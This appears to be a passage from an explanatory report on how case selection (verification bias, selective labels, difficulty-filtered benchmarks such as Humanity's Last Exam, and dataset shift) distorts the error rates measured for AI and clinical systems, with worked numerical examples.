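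The paper's methods section rightly describes its harm rates as indicators for "the selected case set rather than real-world clinical event rates". The benchmark gives good evidence that models can omit critical actions in realistic consultations, and that some do so much more often than others. It does not show how many patients in a health system would receive severely harmful advice.

### How the rate travelled without its caveat

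In January 2026 PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the most sophisticated AI models produce severely harmful recommendations "in up to 22.2% of medical cases". The article explains that the cases were consultations in which doctors sought extra expertise, but it omits the caveat about straightforward visits and inpatients. The phrase "medical cases" also sounds like it covers all of medicine.

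The 22.2% was also the rate for the worst of 31 models, while the best model's rate was about 9%. The article reports that the best models made severe errors in 11.8 to 14.6 of every 100 cases, but those figures count errors, and one case can contain several. Treating errors as cases makes the best models look worse than they were, even on the selected cases.

Research papers have repeated the rate in a similar way. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, cite potential for severe harm "in up to 24.6% of cases" as evidence that accuracy on benchmarks is a poor guide to clinical safety. They describe where the cases came from but omit the original paper's warning about generalising. Their argument doesn't need the rate to hold for ordinary visits, because it is enough that a model does well on exams and badly on these consultations. But a reader who takes the 24.6% from their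 introduction could easily mistake it for a rate in everyday use.

Their own experiment shows how much a harm rate can depend on where the questions come from. One model answered questions from three medical datasets, and a panel of five language models, including the one that had written the answers, scored each answer for seven kinds of harm. The scorers flagged 13.4% of answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 9.0% of answers to Indian postgraduate entrance questions, and 2.9% of answers to questions about biomedical research. The model and the scorers were the same each time, so the more than fourfold difference comes mostly from the questions. (The researchers excluded 151 empty answers, none of them to the research questions, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

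### When the system's output decides who gets checked

A tester who has avoided referral effects still needs to know the correct answer for each case. In medicine, this often requires an expensive or invasive procedure that doctors reserve for patients who seem likely to have the disease. *Verification bias* arises when who gets the confirming test depends on the output of the system under test or on a clinician's suspicion.

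*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. Men below the threshold rarely get one, so little is known about how many of them have cancer. Biopsies on all of them would show how many do, but would put many healthy men through an unpleasant procedure. The problem is especially common in screening, where people have no symptoms and a positive result is usually the only reason to investigate.

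Suppose an AI system examines 10,000 patients and flags 1,000. All the flagged patients get the confirming test, and so does a random sample of 900 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Patients who got the confirming test | 1,000 | 900 |
| Diseased patients found | 400 | 10 |

An analyst who uses only the 1,900 patients with a confirmed result finds 410 with the disease, 400 of whom the system flagged. That gives a sensitivity of 400/410, or 97.6%. Of the 1,490 patients without the disease, the system cleared 890, so its specificity appears to be 59.7%.

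Both figures are badly wrong because the analyst has counted every flagged patient but only a tenth of the unflagged ones. The calculation therefore leaves out nine-tenths of the missed cases, which makes sensitivity look too high, and nine-tenths of the correctly cleared patients, which makes specificity look too low. Pavlou and colleagues describe errors in the same directions in studies that verify only positive results. With no negative results verified, the calculation would give any system a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

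### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes proposed a simple remedy in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, their method uses the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it. In the example, 900 of the unflagged patients were verified, and 10 of them (1.11%) had the disease. Applying that rate to all 9,000 unflagged patients gives 100 with the disease and 8,900 without. The corrected sensitivity is 400/(400 + 100), or 80%, and the corrected specificity is 8,900/(8,900 + 600), or 93.7%.

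Write $T^+$ for a flag, $T^-$ for no flag and $D$ for disease. The corrected sensitivity is

$$\frac{P(T^+)\,P(D\mid T^+)}{P(T^+)\,P(D\mid T^+)+P(T^-)\,P(D\mid T^-)} = \frac{0.1\times 0.4}{0.1\times 0.4+0.9\times 0.0111}=0.80.$$

The shares of patients with and without a flag come from all 10,000 patients, and only the disease rates come from the verified ones.

| | Verified patients only | Corrected |
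|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97.6% | 80% |
| Specificity | 59.7% | 93.7% |
| Prevalence | 21.6% | 5% |
| Overall error rate | 32.1% | 7% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 40% | 40% |

The uncorrected analysis overstates the system's overall error rate, at 32% instead of 7%, but understates how often it misses disease, which is probably what a safety reviewer cares about most. The system misses one diseased patient in five, but the rate among verified patients is only about one in 41. The share of alarms that are true does not change, because every flagged patient had the confirming test. An organisation that reviews only what its system flags can therefore measure this share accurately and still know almost nothing about missed cases. The same applies to an AI company whose staff read only the conversations that an automatic monitor flags.

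The corrected sensitivity is also much less certain than it looks. Each diseased patient found among the 900 represents ten of the 9,000, so finding a few more or fewer would change the result a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed patients is about 48 to 183, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 69% to 89%.

The uncertainty increases greatly if fewer unflagged patients get the confirming test. A random sample of 90 would contain one diseased patient on average. It would have a 37% chance of containing none, and the corrected sensitivity would then be 100%. Finding one would give the right answer, 80%, and finding two would give 67%. The simulation study that uses the PSA example also found that correction methods are inadequate when a study contains few false negatives. This is a problem for safety work because better systems produce fewer false negatives.

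### When the reason for checking is not on record

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same recorded data, those who got the confirming test are as likely to have the disease as those who didn't. Testing a random sample of unflagged patients meets this condition by design, but in ordinary practice a doctor decides whom to test and may use information that isn't in the record.

Suppose doctors had chosen the 900 unflagged patients because many of them looked unwell. If the doctors recorded the symptoms, an analyst can apply the correction separately to patients with and without them. Say 1,000 of the 9,000 had symptoms. Doctors tested 500 of these and found 9 with the disease, and they tested 400 of the 8,000 without symptoms and found 1. This gives an estimated 9 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 38 missed patients and a sensitivity of 91%. Ignoring the symptoms would have given 80%. The better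 estimate is fragile, though, because one patient accounts for 20 of the 38.

Splitting patients into groups gets harder as the number of reasons for testing grows. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to a prostate cancer study in which the combined results of three screening tests influenced who got the confirming test. Three positive-or-negative tests give eight combinations of results, and some combinations may include very few verified patients.

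If the doctors did not record the symptoms, the analyst cannot make this adjustment, and the corrected sensitivity can be too low or too high. If only one in 500 of the 8,100 untested patients has the disease, the system has missed about 26 patients in total, and its true sensitivity is 94%, higher than the corrected estimate of 80%. But if patients went untested because they were too frail for the procedure, and 3% of them have the disease, the system has missed about 253 in total, and its true sensitivity is only 61%. The verified data are the same in both cases, with 10 diseased patients among 900.

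Researchers sometimes give a less demanding check to patients who would otherwise go unverified. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of a lung scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan, only 57 had angiography, the confirming X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any sign of an embolism during follow-up.

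A weaker check on negative results tends to make a test look better. If follow-up found only half of the 100 patients the AI system missed, its sensitivity would appear to be 400/450, or 89%, instead of 80%. The Swedish trial also had to rely on follow-up for women whom screening had cleared. This affects its estimates of sensitivity more than its comparison between the two groups, because it followed both groups in the same way.

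### Outcomes that depend on a human decision

Sometimes no confirming test can supply the missing answer. US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and courts use software to predict which defendants would fail to return or commit another crime. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that the software is meant to predict.

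*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem that arises when the known outcome for a case, its label, exists only because of someone's choice. Lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they grant the loan, and doctors learn a test result only if they order the test. According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people hope to improve. The problem is called verification bias when the AI system's own output influences the choice.

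The problem is worst when the decision-maker knows something that isn't in the records. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 600 whose families came to court, and 10% of them fail to return. The other 400 have less support, and 30% of them would have failed to return. An algorithm trained on the records and outcomes of the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for everyone, and a test on released defendants will confirm that estimate. If a court then uses the estimate to release all 1,000, it should expect 180 failures instead of the predicted 100.

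Kleinberg and Lakkaraju, with other colleagues, dealt with this by using differences between judges. Courts often assign cases to judges in a way that is close to random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants but release different shares of them. This makes possible a comparison that the 2017 paper calls *contraction*. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 cases:

- The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 120 of them fail to return.
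- The strict judge releases 800, and 100 fail to return.
- The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and the researchers pretend to jail the 100 with the highest risk. The records show that 35 of these failed to return.
- The remaining 800 include 120 − 35 = 85 failures, compared with the strict judge's 100 at the same release rate.

Every outcome in this comparison is known, so the researchers don't need to guess what jailed defendants would have done. But the method can evaluate only release rates below the lenient judge's 90%, and it leaves that judge's first 100 decisions to jail in place. It therefore tests an algorithm that jails additional people, and gives no information about defendants whom even lenient judges would jail.

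Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues combined several strategies of this kind in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated in one policy simulation that using the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Simulated crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. Some of the people the algorithm would release had been jailed, so these estimates depend partly on assumptions about what they would have done if released. The researchers also point out that judges may care about things other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. An algorithm that predicts missed court dates well could still seem worse to a judge who is mainly worried about violence.

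Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) studies how emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack. Test results exist only for the patients the doctors choose. The researchers trained a model to predict risk and looked for patients on whom the doctors and the model disagreed. They found that doctors mistakenly tested many patients whom the model could identify as low-risk and who benefited little from the tests. Doctors also failed to test some high-risk patients, who went on to have serious heart problems or die.

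Selective labels cause trouble in the untested group. A doctor may have had a good reason not to test a patient who looked high-risk on paper, so the missing result doesn't prove a mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore examined what happened to these patients afterwards. A natural experiment also supported their findings. It relied on the fact that some hospital shifts test more patients than others for reasons unrelated to the patients, much as some judges release more defendants. Later health events are a less direct check than the heart test, but without them the researchers could have measured only unnecessary tests, not missed patients.

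### Cases that nobody would have tested

Differences between decision-makers cannot help correct for selection where everyone decides the same way. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that standard corrections for selection often fail on selective labels even if the records contain everything relevant. These corrections use cases with known outcomes to represent similar cases without them. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, giving extra weight to the tested patients cannot help, because none of them belongs to that group.

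De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts consistently make the same decision, analysts can fill in the outcome that decision implies, for example by treating patients whom every doctor would decline to test as free of the disease. They also propose using this consistency to check whether a model trained on the available labels is likely to be unreliable.

Experts may agree because they share a mistake. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors put too much weight on typical symptoms such as chest pain. If doctors consistently fail to test patients with unusual symptoms, labelling those patients "no heart attack" would reward a model that makes the same mistake and penalise one that doesn't. Using expert agreement to fill in missing outcomes is therefore safest where there is separate evidence that the experts are right.

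An analyst using a hospital database can make this assumption unintentionally. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as $Y = ZY^*$, where $Y^*$ is the true outcome and $Z$ is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if not. An untested patient gets $Y = 0$, the same value as a tested patient without the disease. In the example of the 10,000 patients, an analyst who read these zeros as absence of disease would add 8,100 people to the disease-free group. Specificity would be 93.7%, which is about right, but sensitivity would still be 97.6%. The plausible specificity might well lead the analyst to trust the sensitivity too.

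### Reporting a range

Analysts who cannot defend any of these assumptions can report a range of possible error rates. In the same example, the sensitivity would be 97.6% if none of the 8,100 untested patients had the disease, and 4.7% if all of them had it. The naive figure is therefore the highest value consistent with the data, though a reader would probably take it for a neutral estimate.

A range from 4.7% to 97.6% is too wide to support any decision, so a further assumption is needed to narrow it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that many earlier methods assumed past decisions depended only on recorded data. It develops narrower bounds on a model's performance for when that assumption is false, using the recorded data to limit how much the unobserved outcomes could differ from the observed ones.

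In the example, suppose clinicians are confident that the disease rate among the 8,100 untested patients is between half and twice the 1.11% found in the tested unflagged patients. The system would then have missed between 55 and 190 patients, and its sensitivity would be between 68% and 88%. A hospital that requires at least 60% could accept the system, and one that requires 90% should reject it. A hospital that requires 80% can't tell whether the system qualifies without testing more unflagged patients. The range ignores sampling error, which would widen it.

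Uneven testing can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies what analysts can learn about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose a system flags 200 of the 250 diseased patients in each of two groups, so its true sensitivity is 80% in both. If doctors test a random half of the unflagged patients in one group and a random twentieth in the other, they would find about 25 of the 50 missed patients in the first group and two or three in the second. An uncorrected analysis would report a sensitivity of 89% for the group tested more and 99% for the group tested less.

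## Difficulty filters: tests built from cases that models or people get wrong

Many builders of general AI tests deliberately select hard cases with a *difficulty filter*, a rule that keeps a case because people or models found it hard. Referral archives also contain hard cases, but as a by-product of medical care.

Test builders filter for difficulty because older tests stop separating models. Two Qwen models score 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, a test of materials science, but are 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder test in the same field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) set out to compare how 56 benchmarks rank models, but dropped four because the models' scores were too close together to rank. Questions that every model gets right cost money to run and add nothing to a comparison, so removing them makes sense for that purpose. But it also makes the resulting score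 a misleading measure of how often the system fails.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered test is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Before experts could submit a question, software tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

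The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. Expert reviewers narrowed these to about 6,000 candidates, and the final public set has 2,500. Some of the attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question, because the organisers encouraged contributors to change a question if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The share of attempts that yielded a question, 13,000 out of 70,000, is therefore not the models' failure rate on expert questions.

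At first, GPT-4o got only 2.7% right and o1 got 8.0%. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design" and gives 25.3% for GPT-5, which came out after the test. By November 2026 the top score had risen to 74.2%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the model of that name, with tools.

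Some of the rise comes from the tools. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on the model. That difference of about eight points is small next to the 66-point rise, so most of the improvement is in the models themselves.

Neither 8% nor 74.2% is the accuracy a user would see, because nobody's work consists only of questions that the models of 2024 got wrong. Suppose 5% of a researcher's questions are as hard as these, and a model errs on 2% of the rest. With the early-2025 score of 8%, the researcher would see an error rate of 0.05 × 92% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.5%. With the November 2026 score of 74.2%, and the same performance on the other questions, the rate would be 3.2%. If only one question in 200 is that hard, the error rate falls from about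 2.5% to 2.1%, a change the researcher might not notice. The test scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show how many of a researcher's questions are this hard.

### What happens on a second try

A filter that keeps the items a model failed selects some that it failed by chance as well as those it finds difficult, because models do not always give the same answer twice. For example, a pool might contain 800 items that the model fails 5% of the time and 200 that it fails 60% of the time. The builder runs the model once and keeps the items it fails.

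| | Items in the pool | Expected failures on the first try (kept) | Expected failures when the kept items are run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items (5% failure) | 800 | 40 | 2 |
| Hard items (60% failure) | 200 | 120 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 74 |

The model got all 160 kept items wrong when the builder selected them. On a second run, it gets 74 of them wrong, or about 46%. Its error rate on the whole pool is 16%. The model has not changed, so the drop from 100% to 46% does not reflect improvement.

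The fall from 100% to 46% is *regression to the mean*. Forty of the kept items are easy ones that the model happened to get wrong, and it will get nearly all of them right next time. The model also got some of the hard items wrong by chance, since it answers each of them correctly 40% of the time.

The covariance rule from the start of the report gives the rest of the gap. An item gets into this test exactly when the model fails it, so its chance of selection $s$ equals its chance of error $e$. The error rate on a second run is therefore

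$$\frac{E[e^2]}{E[e]} \;=\; E[e] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{E[e]} \;=\; 0.16 + \frac{0.0484}{0.16} \;=\; 0.46.$$

Because a variance cannot be negative, filtering on a model's own failures never makes that model look better than it does on the full pool, and makes it look worse unless every item is equally hard for it.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies the opposite selection, in which an AI system tries several changes and keeps the one that measured best. The paper uses the breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$, which also fits this example. $S$ is how far the selected group stood out when measured, here 100 − 16 = 84 points. $h^2$ is the share of the measured variation that is real, here 0.0484/0.1344 = 0.36. $R$ is how far the selected items still stand out on a second run, here about 30 points. Leaderboards have the same problem in reverse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026)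 points out that sorting models by score selects favourable noise along with ability, so the top model has probably been lucky.

Builders can remove most of the effect of chance by running each item several times, but this makes the test less representative of the pool. If the builder keeps only items that the model fails four times in a row, about 26 survive, nearly all from the hard group. The model's error rate on these items in another run is about 60%. This figure is more repeatable than the 46% from filtering on a single run, but it is a worse estimate of the pool's 16% error rate.

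Humanity's Last Exam shows much less regression than the example. The filter models had failed every exact-answer question, and on retesting four of them scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the full set. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The rule for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the set, also let in some that one model had answered correctly. The regression was probably small because several models had to fail and the question writers were aiming for hard questions, so few easy ones got through by chance.

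The filter may also inflate measured overconfidence. Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer, and found a typical gap of more than 70 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In the example above, a model that stated 84% confidence on every item would be perfectly calibrated over the pool, but it would be right on only 54% of the kept items and look badly overconfident. A large gap does reveal a real weakness, because a model that could tell which items were hard for it would not have one. But the size of the gap on a filtered test is no guide to its size on ordinary questions.

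### Wrong answer keys look like hard questions

If the answer key is wrong for a question, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A difficulty filter therefore raises the share of items with wrong keys. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong key, and a model is marked wrong on all 20 and on 16% of the other 980. The filter keeps 177 items, of which 20, or 11%, have a wrong key, compared with 2% in the pool. Correct answers to these 20 items are marked wrong on every run, so their scores do not regress to the mean, and a perfect model would score only 89% on the filtered test.

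Checking the answers to expert-level questions is slow. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, though the organisers later ran audits and paid people to report errors. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, since a reviewer may not know a relevant paper.

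*HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked the questions and repaired faulty ones. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been faulty. Models also tended to be more confident on faulty items, which suggests that some of the overconfidence in the original results came from correct answers being marked wrong. Faulty items probably also account for some of Claude Fable 5.2's remaining 26% error rate, but finding out how much would require checking the questions it missed.

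Filters can remove realistic questions as well as easy ones. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam dropped questions whose answers were easy to find on the web, though people often ask chatbots such questions. They report that scores were similar afterwards, but there is no general guarantee of this. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) discusses a different filter, which removes questions a model may have seen in training, and explains that the remaining questions may not represent the original test.

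### When one of the contestants chose the questions

Since the bias depends on a model's own failures, it should be largest for the model that did the filtering and its close relatives. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this on 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and needed separate training for each task, so their scores are only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it repeated the same filtering with each model in turn.

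The method, *adversarial filtering*, works in rounds. The researchers trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using the filter model's internal representation of each question as input. If enough classifiers predicted a question's answer correctly, the researchers discarded the question as easy. They repeated this until they found few easy questions left to discard. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

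Nearly all models scored lower after filtering, and lower still when the filter model was stronger. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filter got stronger, perhaps because weak models do better than strong ones on some questions, and a strong filter leaves those questions in.

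The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Almost every model fell several places when the filter used the same base model, and none rose. The weakest models could not fall because they were already at the bottom. Some of the other changes in rank were noise, since the scores were bunched between 35% and 45% and a few questions could move a model several places. But noise would have moved some models up under their own filter, so it does not explain the consistent drop.

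Five people had labelled each question, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed on the questions it kept. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

They suggested that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the penalty among them. Humanity's Last Exam used a group, and its early results show no obvious sign that the filter models were penalized more than others. Grok 2, which was not used for filtering, scored 3.0%, between two models that were, GPT-4o (2.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1%). This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how Grok 2 would have compared with them on the unfiltered questions.

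*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a newer test of medical safety in Japanese, filters in the other direction, keeping harmful questions only if at least two of five model families refused to answer them. This could inflate those families' scores, since refusing is the safe response. Models from the filtering families did score higher than the rest, but the researchers attribute this to the strength of the Claude and GPT models rather than to the filter. They reasoned that a filtering bias should raise scores for all five families, and should raise them most for the exact model versions used in the filter. However, only Claude Sonnet 4 was in both the filter and the main evaluation, so the comparison between versions could easily miss a moderate bias.

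Rankings on a hard test can be stable if the models' scores are far enough apart. *FrontierMat* resampled its problems at random 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. Its lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which problems were drawn. But every sample came from the same set of problems, so this result doesn't show how the models would rank if the problems had been selected differently.

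### Puzzle cases in medicine

In medicine, people usually do the filtering. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected images from radiologists at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists picked 50 difficult ones. For each case, readers saw a single image with no patient history and had to name the most specific diagnosis. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

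Datta and colleagues call their set "deliberately spectrum-biased" and explain that they built it to test the models' limits, not to represent routine cases. Board-certified radiologists had an error rate of 17% on it and trainees 55%, which is clearly not how often they misread scans in a normal week. GPT-5's 70% is likewise not an estimate of its everyday error rate.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that these models were unfit to diagnose difficult images alone in 2025. That matters in practice because, in a pilot survey of ten radiologists and trainees, many said they used chatbots to discuss difficult scans. Hard cases represent that use better than routine ones do. But the set is small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's score runs from 20% to 42%. The trainees' scores are also doubtful, because the paper reports 45% overall but between 53% and 58% on every type of scan.

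Other researchers use puzzle cases that medical journals have published for teaching. In 2025 Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of doctors, on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. It was right on about 80% of cases, and 85.5% in its most expensive configuration, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%.

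One objection is that the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines, which they would have used in practice. Another is that they were generalists, while the cases came from many specialties and would normally have gone to a specialist. The set also contained no healthy patients and no one with a minor complaint that would clear up by itself, so it could not show how often the system would order needless tests or diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. Microsoft's researchers acknowledged this limit.

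The way journals choose cases also makes the comparison between doctors and AI unfair. A case is more likely to be published if it puzzled the doctors who first saw it, so doctors play the same role as Phang's filter model. Suppose doctors and an AI system each err on 16% of the 1,000 items in the example above, but the items that are hard for one are unrelated to those that are hard for the other. If an editor keeps the items a doctor got wrong, similar doctors will err on 46% of them and the AI on 16%, a 30-point gap between equally good diagnosticians. In reality the same diseases are often hard for both, which would shrink the gap.

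Radiology's Last Exam may have had the opposite bias. Its reviewers accepted only diagnoses that both had encountered in the past five years and that a reader could make from the image alone. These rules favour cases that an experienced radiologist can solve. Humanity's Last Exam likewise chose questions because models failed them, and each question's writer already knew the answer, so part of the gap between models and experts came from how the questions were written and chosen. Some of the measured differences may still be real. The 60-point gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors, for example, is hard to explain by selection alone, but its size depends as much on the cases and the working conditions as on the diagnosticians.

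### Whether passing hard cases shows safety on easy ones

If every system found the same cases hard and always failed the hardest ones first, a hard test would still give a useful guarantee. A system that could handle the most difficult cases would also manage the routine ones, and its error rate on the test would be a ceiling on its error rate in use.

This idea has some support. On *FrontierMat*, models that did better on the rest of the test also tended to do better on any given problem, with a median correlation of 0.36 among the problems on which scores differed. The ceiling also holds by construction for a model tested on its own failures. But it need not hold for a later model. Suppose a new model errs on 5% of the 160 items that the old model failed and on 8% of the 840 items that the old model passed. Its error rate would be 5% on the filtered test but 7.5% on the whole pool. This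 could happen if developers concentrated on hard benchmark questions and let performance on some routine task get worse.

"Hard" also usually means hard for people. NIST has found that question writers' difficulty labels match poorly with how hard the questions are for models, and the best models still fail some tasks that a child can do.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of such tasks, with 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows several coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the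 Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try across a whole family of prompts, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several tries, they could solve every family, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably. The single-try figure is more relevant to someone who asks one question and checks the answer, while a company that runs the same task thousands of times without checking needs the stricter one.

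These results refute the claim that strong models no longer fail on easy tasks, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, however it was found. Models of this generation can produce research-level mathematics but sometimes miscount mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on text. Success on difficult text questions is therefore especially poor evidence that a system can read a simple picture.

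Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure the error rate in deployment either, because its builders also selected for failure. They chose which abilities to test by collecting examples of elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media. They then wrote new seed prompts and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. OpenAI similarly favored difficult cases in its Challenging Prompts, which test safety.

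The filter was loose. With five models and four tries each, a prompt had 20 chances to cause an error. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the prompt would pass the filter 64% of the time, and even at 1% it would pass 18% of the time. Many of the prompts may therefore be ones that models rarely fail, which helps explain how the top models could reach 98% on a test built from prompts that had caused errors. Those models were also newer than some or all of the five used for filtering.

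A 2% to 4% single-try error rate could therefore be well above the rate on the simple tasks that users bring, most of which the filter would probably have excluded. It could also understate the rate for someone whose work is mostly reading signs and counting objects in photographs. Prompts that all five models answered correctly on every try never became seeds, so the benchmark may well miss a later model's new failures on similar tasks.

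## Recency and dataset shift: tests drawn from another time or place

A test set can represent one hospital's patients well and still give the wrong error rate for another hospital, or for the same hospital five years later. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it receives in use. Testers often cause it by using whatever cases are available, usually an archive of old ones from a single institution. They can also cause it by keeping only very recent cases, which they do so that the answers can't have been in the model's training data.

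### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be what the system sees, such as a scan or a list of symptoms, and $y$ the correct answer. Let $P$ denote probabilities in the test data and $Q$ probabilities in deployment.

| What changes | In symbols | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | $P(x)\neq Q(x)$, but $P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$ | A research archive holds mostly older people's brain scans, and the clinic sees more young people |
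| The prevalence (label shift) | $P(y)\neq Q(y)$, but $P(x\mid y)=Q(x\mid y)$ | Pneumonia is more common in January than in August |
| The relation between input and outcome (concept shift) | $P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)$ | A new guideline changes which patients count as having the disease |

The brain scan example comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), and the pneumonia season example comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists new diagnostic criteria among the causes of concept shift, which it calls the most severe kind of shift. A change in prevalence also alters $P(y\mid x)$, because a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during an epidemic, but this effect is predictable. Concept shift covers the changes in $P(y\mid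 x)$ that prevalence can't explain.

Selecting cases can produce the same shifts inside a single hospital. According to Castro and colleagues, selecting patients by what their scans show has much the same effect as testing on a different population, and discarding blurred images is similar to changing the scanner. Balancing the numbers of sick and healthy patients changes the prevalence of disease. If selection depends on both the image and the diagnosis, as in many curated benchmarks, it can create associations between them that don't exist among patients in general.

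### What unlabelled data can correct

Hospitals have plenty of new scans but few confirmed diagnoses, so they need to know which shifts they can correct without labels. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the error rate measured for each kind of input still holds, and a tester can reweight the test cases to match the inputs seen in deployment. Reweighting fails for any kind of input that the test set lacks.

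Lipton and colleagues show how to correct for a change in prevalence using the system's own outputs. Suppose a system flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. In August 1% of patients have pneumonia, so it flags 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.7% of them. In January it flags 13.5%. If the 80% and 10% still hold, the prevalence in January is

$$\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.135-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=5\%.$$

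The system now misses 100 pneumonia patients per 10,000 people, up from 20 in August, though its overall error rate has risen only from 10.1% to 10.5%. The method works even if the system is inaccurate, as long as the system flags sick and healthy patients at different rates.

An analyst who assumed covariate shift would estimate a much lower prevalence from the same data. In August, 7.5% of flagged patients and 0.2% of the others had pneumonia. If those rates still held in January, the prevalence would be 0.135 × 7.5% + 0.865 × 0.2% = 1.2%. The share of patients flagged can't show which assumption is right, and Lipton and colleagues point out that the problem has no solution unless the analyst assumes something stayed the same.

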